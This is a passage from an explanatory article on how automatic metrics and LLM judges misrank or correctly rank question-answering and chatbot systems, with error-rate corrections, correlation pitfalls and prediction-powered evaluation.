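The errors then shrink the gap but can't reverse it, as long as σ and λ add up to less than 1. The crude metric shrinks the gap from five points to two. If the verdicts on the two systems are independent, it therefore needs about 4,600 questions for a 97.5% chance of putting B first, compared with about 610 for perfect grading. With the better metric, more questions only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

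An LLM judge that makes many errors on individual judgements can still rank systems correctly, but it can also misrank them. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports that LLM judges made many errors on single mathematics comparisons, even though their accuracy often exceeded 80%, but consistently identified the better model overall. On Natural Questions in EVOUNA, however, the GPT-3.5 judge was so strict with long answers that it ranked the human graders' top system last.

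### Recovering the true scores

Anyone who knows a metric's error rates can solve the first formula for the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{m-\lambda}{1-\sigma-\lambda}$$

This gives (0.680 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.70 for A and (0.6125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.75 for B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

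Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction for LLM judges. They show that an uncorrected score tends to be too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers (σ = 0.1) and accepts 30% of incorrect ones (λ = 0.3), the score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

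In practice, the error rates are estimates from a sample that both people and the metric have graded. If *n* is the number of responses that only the metric grades, and the graded sample contains *n*<sub>right</sub> correct responses and *n*<sub>wrong</sub> wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1-\sigma-\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,\sigma(1-\sigma)}{n_{\text{right}}} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

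If people grade 200 of B's responses and find 150 correct, the corrected accuracy has a margin of ±6.7 points, however many more responses the metric grades. The 75% accuracy from the human verdicts alone has a smaller margin, ±6.0 points. The correction is more useful when the graded sample is chosen to include many wrong responses, because only the metric's error rates have to hold for the benchmark.

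Estimating one pair of error rates for all systems would save a lot of grading, but it can make a comparison worse. If the researcher pools the graded responses of A and B, the formula subtracts λ from both scores and divides the results by about 0.82. A's false lead then grows from 6.8 points to 8.2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with two small open-weight models on MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Youden's *J* (1 − σ − λ) was 0.38 for Qwen's responses but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right responses from its wrong ones.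 Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points in Qwen's favour to 52.8 in Gemma's, too wide to be useful.

Checking whether *J* differs between systems is sensible but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in *J* included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

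### Twelve systems in 2023

The models in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues are long out of date, but the study clearly shows what happens when a new answer style enters a ranking. Ten of its twelve systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were the same OpenAI model, InstructGPT, with different prompts. One prompt contained 64 example questions with short answers, and the other had no examples. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the systems on the 301 questions. The LLM judge was also InstructGPT.

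| System | Exact match | BEM | LLM judge | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Exact match ranked the two InstructGPT entries last, but human graders ranked the one given examples first and the one without examples joint fourth. Exact match understated the accuracy of the ten search-based systems by 13 to 22 points, and InstructGPT's by 42 points with examples and 59 without. The examples raised InstructGPT's human-graded score by only 4.4 points but its exact-match score by 21.3, so they mostly changed how it worded its answers.

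The next table gives Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking and the human ranking. The first column is from the paper, and the second leaves out InstructGPT and uses the published accuracies of the other ten systems.

| Metric | All twelve systems | Without InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| BEM | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLM judge | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Even exact match ranked the ten similar systems fairly well, although it rejected many of their correct answers. Testing it only on those systems would have given little warning of how badly it would underrate InstructGPT. The human ranking is also uncertain. With 301 questions, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and many neighbouring systems differ by less than that.

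BEM and the InstructGPT judge accepted most of InstructGPT's correct answers, but both wrongly ranked the version without examples above the one with them. The version without examples often gave long answers with additional claims. Human graders rejected 86 of its answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of those contained claims no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, which they also tried as a judge, accepted nine.

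The researchers repeated the comparison with seven of the systems on 444 TREC questions from 2002, which come with answer patterns. The patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human graders did, except for the two InstructGPT entries. The patterns also ranked a heavily engineered system from 2002 above every newer one, and only human grading put InstructGPT above it.

### Correlations based on a few systems

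*CUS-QA*, a benchmark of questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, reports how well the same metrics correlate with human judgement on single answers and on whole systems. The answer-level correlations are with right-or-wrong human verdicts. The system-level figures are Spearman correlations, averaged over six combinations of country and language. ChrF measures the overlap of short runs of characters.

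| Metric | Text: answers | Text: systems | Images: answers | Images: systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| BLEURT | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B judge | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The overlap metrics are mediocre on single answers to text questions but rank the systems well. The paper's discussion says that BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L all exceed 0.85 at system level on text, but in its table only chrF does; BLEU reaches 0.73. The paper attributes the good text results to the many names among the answers, which leave little room for rewording. On images, all three overlap metrics do worse, and BERTScore falls from 0.82 to −0.27.

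Each of these rankings contains only five models. With five models and no ties, Spearman's rho moves in steps of 0.1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9. A random ranking reaches at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. Averaging over six combinations helps less than it seems to, because the same models appear in all of them. The models were also far apart on text: on Czech questions in Czech, the best scored 60% and the worst 23% according to the judge. On images, scores ranged only from 2% to 19%, which may be partly why the overlap metrics ranked the models less well there.

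The Llama judge's errors on text nearly cancelled out. On average, it wrongly accepted 5% of all responses and wrongly rejected 4%, so it overstated accuracy by only about one point. The errors balanced because only 33% of responses were correct. If the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect responses stayed the same but the model were right 75% of the time, the judge would wrongly reject about 9% of all responses and wrongly accept 2%, understating the model's accuracy by about seven points.

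*Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports even higher correlations for VQAonline, a dataset of image questions from the Stack Exchange forums with accepted answers averaging 173 words. Ten experts in different fields each graded six models' answers to 20 questions as incorrect, partially correct or correct, giving 1,200 verdicts in total. The researchers averaged each model's scores and calculated Pearson's *r* over the six averages. The correlation was 0.975 for a judge based on Llama 2, 0.971 for METEOR, 0.900 for BERTScore and 0.874 for ROUGE-L.

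Despite the 1,200 verdicts, each correlation is calculated from only six points, one per model. The approximate 95% interval is 0.75 to 1.00 for METEOR and 0.21 to 0.99 for ROUGE-L. The models' average human scores were 0.76, 0.57, 0.50, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.10, so two models were far worse than the rest. A metric that gave those two 0 and the others 1 would also have a correlation of 0.874, although it couldn't rank the four better models. Even METEOR, with its near-perfect correlation, may not rank the middle models correctly. On the full dataset, it scored MiniGPT-4 slightly above LLaVA, while the experts had given LLaVA 0.50 and MiniGPT-4 0.37.

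A single very weak or very strong system can inflate the correlation between metric scores and human scores. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this point about search engines. TREC evaluations often include dozens of systems of widely varying quality, but developers usually need to choose among a few good ones or detect the effect of a small change. Adding systems that vary more in quality raises the correlation without making a judge better at telling similar systems apart. A more informative test would count how often the metric picks the better system in pairs of similar quality.

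Recent LLM judges can still rank systems poorly. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges choose between two chatbot responses in 4,000 comparisons on which a user had already voted. The study therefore tested agreement on preferences rather than on correct answers. Kappa with the users' votes was low for every judge, with a median of 0.22, but tau with the human ranking of the nine systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of 0.30 but differed from the human ranking on two of the 36 pairs of systems. This can happen because individual users' votes are noisy and averaging removes much of the noise.

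Randomly distributed errors could have produced the observed tau for each of the five judges, so a ranking of only nine systems can't show whether a judge has a systematic bias. A direct comparison did show bias in three of the judges, which favoured systems from their own provider more than human voters did.

### When a biased metric beats a human study

Human verdicts are a better guide to quality than a metric's scores, but a small human study can still favour the wrong system by chance. If people grade 100 responses each from systems A and B in the earlier example, they will wrongly rank A first about 21% of the time. A metric that accepts 90% of A's correct responses, 88% of B's and 5% of wrong ones is slightly biased against B, but with 3,000 questions it would wrongly rank A first only about 1% of the time. These figures again assume independent verdicts.

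In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) developed this argument with data on machine translation and summarisation. They treated human scores as unbiased but highly variable, and metric scores as biased but stable. To separate bias from variance, they repeatedly resampled the data and checked how often each method picked the better of two systems.

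The translation data contained 1,324 pairs of systems. With unlimited text to score, BERTScore would still have picked the wrong system in 8.6% of pairs, and BLEU in 12.7%. BERTScore was about as accurate as a study with 600 human judgements per system, and more accurate than a smaller one. Even a hypothetical annotator who always gave each translation its average human score would have needed about 300 judgements to match BERTScore, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. This annotator would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a difference of one point between two systems on the 100-point scale.

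The advantage holds only if the metric's bias is small for the task. On summaries, the best metrics picked the wrong system in about 29% of pairs, and more data would hardly have helped. Wei and Jia also assume that the human scores are right on average. Most of their translation scores came from crowd workers and researchers, who can rank systems differently from professional linguists.

Han and Kim's results show both possibilities with current judges. On 23 pairs of systems with a clear difference in human votes, they counted how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reproduce the human choice. For two judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. The other three judges did not reliably reproduce the human choice on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested.

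### Rating metrics by the human grading they save

Researchers don't have to choose between a small human study and a large automatic one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose combining them in what they call prediction-powered evaluation. People grade two systems on a random sample of questions, and the metric grades both systems on these and many more. For each question, let *y* be the difference between the systems' human scores and *f* the difference between their metric scores. The estimated difference between the systems is

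$$\hat{d} = \bar{y}_{\text{graded}} + \beta\left(\bar{f}_{\text{ungraded}} - \bar{f}_{\text{graded}}\right)$$

where "graded" means graded by people. The two metric averages have the same expected value, so any bias towards one system cancels out. What remains in the brackets shows whether the human sample happened to contain questions that favoured one of the systems, and the formula adjusts for this. The researcher chooses β to make the estimate as precise as possible. A useless metric gets a β near 0, which leaves the human result almost unchanged.

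When ungraded questions far outnumber graded ones, the share of human grading that the metric saves is approximately the square of Pearson's *r* between *y* and *f*. Gao and colleagues average this square over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means the researcher can get equally precise comparisons with about 40% less human grading.

The better metric from the first example reversed the order of A and B, but it would still be useful here. The table assumes that people grade both systems' responses to 200 questions, that the metric grades responses to a practically unlimited number, and that verdicts on the two systems are independent.

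| Method | Expected lead of B, in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | −6.8 | close to 0 |
| Human verdicts alone | +5.0 | ±8.7 |
| Metric corrected with separate error rates | +5.0 | ±7.5 |
| Prediction-powered evaluation | +5.0 | ±5.5 |

The squared correlation is 0.60, so the combined estimate is as precise as human grading of 500 questions. Answer-level agreement matters again here because the metric has to distinguish right from wrong responses within each system. A constant preference for one system does not make the estimate worse.

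A high ratio therefore doesn't justify using a metric without human grading. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that consistently scores the worse response higher can have the same ratio as one that scores the better response higher. Developers who can't afford any human grading still need evidence that a metric ranks similar systems correctly.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine translation datasets from 2022 to 2024. When they used GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, on its own, its 95% intervals contained the human difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined GEMBA with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. The saving ratio also produced more stable rankings of metrics than system-level correlations did. But in simulations with few human scores, the standard significance test could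 report too many false differences, so the researchers offer a permutation test for small samples.

They leave other tasks for future work. The savings could differ for question answering, because two systems are often both judged right or both judged wrong on a question, which makes *y* 0. How much a metric saves will depend on how well it detects the remaining differences.
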